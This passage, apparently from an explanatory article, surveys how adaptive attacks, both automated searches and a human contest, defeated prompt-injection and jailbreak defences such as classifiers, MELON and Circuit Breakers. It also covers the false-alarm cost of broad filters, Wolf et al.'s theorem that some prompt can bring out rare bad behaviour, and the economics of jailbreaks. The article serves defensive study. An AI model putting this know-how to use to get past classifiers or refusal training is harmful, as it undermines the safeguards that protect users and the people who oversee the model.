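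| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the text to trust | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside data | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Classifier | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Classifier | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions | 0% | 89% | 58% |

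PIGuard and MELON stopped the fixed attack completely but failed against most adapted ones. The other defences did little even against the fixed attack on this model. PIGuard held up best, but the system completed little more than half as many ordinary tasks with it as with no defence. Results differed on GPT-5 Mini, where the fixed attack never worked, with or without a defence, while the adapted attack succeeded 47% to 81% of the time.

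The remaining five defences also failed. Attacks succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist injections, up from a reported 2%. StruQ, another training method, failed in every case, as did Data Sentinel, which checks whether incoming text distracts a model from a secret task. Only the last two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were mainly defences against jailbreaks. RPO adds a protective prompt, and Circuit Breakers retrains the model. Adapted attacks beat RPO 98% of the time and Circuit Breakers 100% of the time.

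The evidence against jailbreak defences in particular therefore comes from attacks on two defences from 2024. Both attacks used the model's token probabilities, which users of most commercial chatbots can't see. For the classifiers in the table, the search received their confidence scores, which a real service would normally hide. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker these advantages on purpose, to test whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take. The 12 defences also didn't include the classifiers that protect Claude and GPT-5 against biological misuse. UK AISI's automated attack needed hundreds of thousands of queries to beat those, while the typical successful search in the table took between 13 and 46.

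People did even better than the automated search. More than 500 took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and people as a group in 100%. The best individual among those who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

The contest results also show roughly how much each defence hindered attackers. With MELON, the share of submissions that succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. With PromptGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. These shares depend heavily on who took part and how often they tried, but they suggest that a breakable defence may still slow attackers considerably, though some don't slow them at all.

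One group of defences wasn't tested because the attacks would nearly always have failed against it. Systems with these defences decide which actions to take before they read any outside data, so an instruction hidden in a web page can't add a new action. This removes the vulnerability instead of blocking one exploit, but it works only when the choice of actions doesn't depend on the data. It also doesn't help with jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user who sets the task.

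### What a wider filter costs

The obvious response to adaptive attackers is a filter that blocks anything resembling an attack, but attacks are so rare that even an accurate filter mostly catches harmless requests. Suppose a service receives a billion requests, of which 1,000 are attacks. A filter catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests:

| | Requests | Flagged | Not flagged |
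| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Harmless | 999,999,000 | 999,999 | 998,999,001 |

Only about one flag in 1,000 is a real attack. In general, if a share π of requests are attacks, and the filter flags a share t of attacks and a share f of harmless requests, then

P(attack | flagged) = tπ / (tπ + f(1 − π)).

f would have to fall to about one in a million for half of the flags to be correct. The 0.1% in the example is not especially pessimistic, since Anthropic's most recent published design flagged 0.05% of real traffic, which would be 500,000 requests in a billion.

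At one minute per flag, a person would need about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work, to review them all. A second filter with the same accuracy would cut the million false alarms to about 1,000 and still flag 980 of the attacks, but only if the two filters made independent mistakes, which is unlikely.

Developers tend to write narrow filters to avoid false alarms, but narrow filters are easier to get around. False alarms also add up across filters. If a developer responds to 20 jailbreaks with 20 separate filters, and each wrongly blocks a different 0.1% of harmless requests, together they block 2%. The developer then has a reason to loosen or remove old filters, which could allow some of the old jailbreaks to work again.

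Checking that a patch still holds also takes a lot of testing. By the 3/m rule, a developer needs about 300,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 100,000. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 474,000 in total. Another round of training changes the model, so the old trials no longer count. Liang and colleagues used 100 requests for their main results, so even a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of 3%.

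### Does some prompt always work?

A mathematical argument suggests that patches of this kind can never be complete. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will bring out any unwanted behaviour that training has made rare but not removed. They treat the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture of two components:

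P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

P₋ is the badly behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before the model has seen a prompt. A scoring function rates every sentence from −1 (very bad behaviour) to +1 (very good behaviour).

The theorem has three main premises. The first is that α is greater than zero. The second is that the bad component really is bad, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ. The third is that the two components stay distinguishable. However much text the bad component has already written, its next sentence s must on average satisfy

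log(P₋(s)/P₊(s)) > β,

where β is a positive number and both probabilities take the earlier text into account. The conclusion is that for any ε > 0, however small, there is a prompt after which the model's average score is below γ + ε. In other words, the right prompt makes the whole model behave almost as badly as its worst component.

Bayes' rule shows why. After a prompt s, the odds that the model is continuing in the bad style are

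α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

If each sentence of the prompt adds β to the log-odds of the bad component, the two components become equally likely after about ln((1 − α)/α)/β sentences. With β = 0.5, that takes about 28 sentences if α is one in a million and about 42 if α is one in a billion. The attacker therefore needs only about 14 more sentences when the bad component is a thousand times rarer.

A non-zero probability alone does not guarantee that some prompt can bring out a behaviour. The theorem also requires a persistent bad style that earlier text can reveal. Brook's chatbot, for example, gives away an ending in one reply out of 10,000 whatever anyone writes, so no prompt can raise the probability. The theorem's third premise fails there because one bad reply does not change the probability that the next will be bad.

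Real models do seem to have something like such styles. Wolf and colleagues tested their account on the 2023 LLaMA models. As they added badly behaved text to the prompt, the model's predictions approached those of a badly behaved component, and prompts built this way did change its behaviour. Many-shot jailbreaking also fits the account, since more examples of compliance make compliance more likely. But the power law for that attack implies that each example adds less to the log-odds than the last, whereas the theorem assumes that every sentence adds at least β on average. The success rate still approaches 100%, but much more slowly.

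A prompt also has to fit into the context window, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. This limit would matter only if β were tiny. At 25 tokens per sentence, a window of a million tokens holds 40,000 sentences, far more than the 28 or 42 in the example. The chat format is a more serious complication. Special markers show the model which text comes from the user, and training can teach it not to behave badly just because the user does. The paper extends its result to conversations, but under stronger assumptions about how the components differ.

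Most importantly, the theorem covers only a model and its prompt, while a commercial service also has classifiers and can suspend accounts. Dozens of sentences of openly bad behaviour might jailbreak a model, but a classifier would easily spot them. A prompt also can't bring out knowledge that the model never learned. The theorem is a good reason not to rely on refusal training alone, but it doesn't prove that every deployed system has a jailbreak that someone could find and use.

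### Making attacks expensive

Even if a working prompt always exists, finding it may take more time, money or skill than it is worth. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* assumes that "every frontier AI model has a price to break" and examines whether that price is high enough. The price was clearly too low for two of the four models, but the other two held up. UK AISI needed more time to break newer models, which is the same kind of gain. Both results mean that fewer people can exploit the vulnerability, though neither shows that it is gone.

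The weakness of this reply is that an attacker pays for the search only once and can then reuse or share the result. If a jailbreak costs $14,000 to find and people use it 10,000 times before the developer blocks it, each use has cost $1.40. If the developer blocks it after 100 uses, each has cost $140, and the next attacker has to start searching again. Even a patch that stops only one exploit is worthwhile if it arrives quickly and the next exploit is expensive to find.

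If a jailbreak isn't patched, the average effort per use falls as more people reuse it. FAR.AI's testers, for example, found the DeepSeek jailbreak on social media, so they didn't have to develop it themselves. The developer of an open-weight model can make attacks harder only before release.
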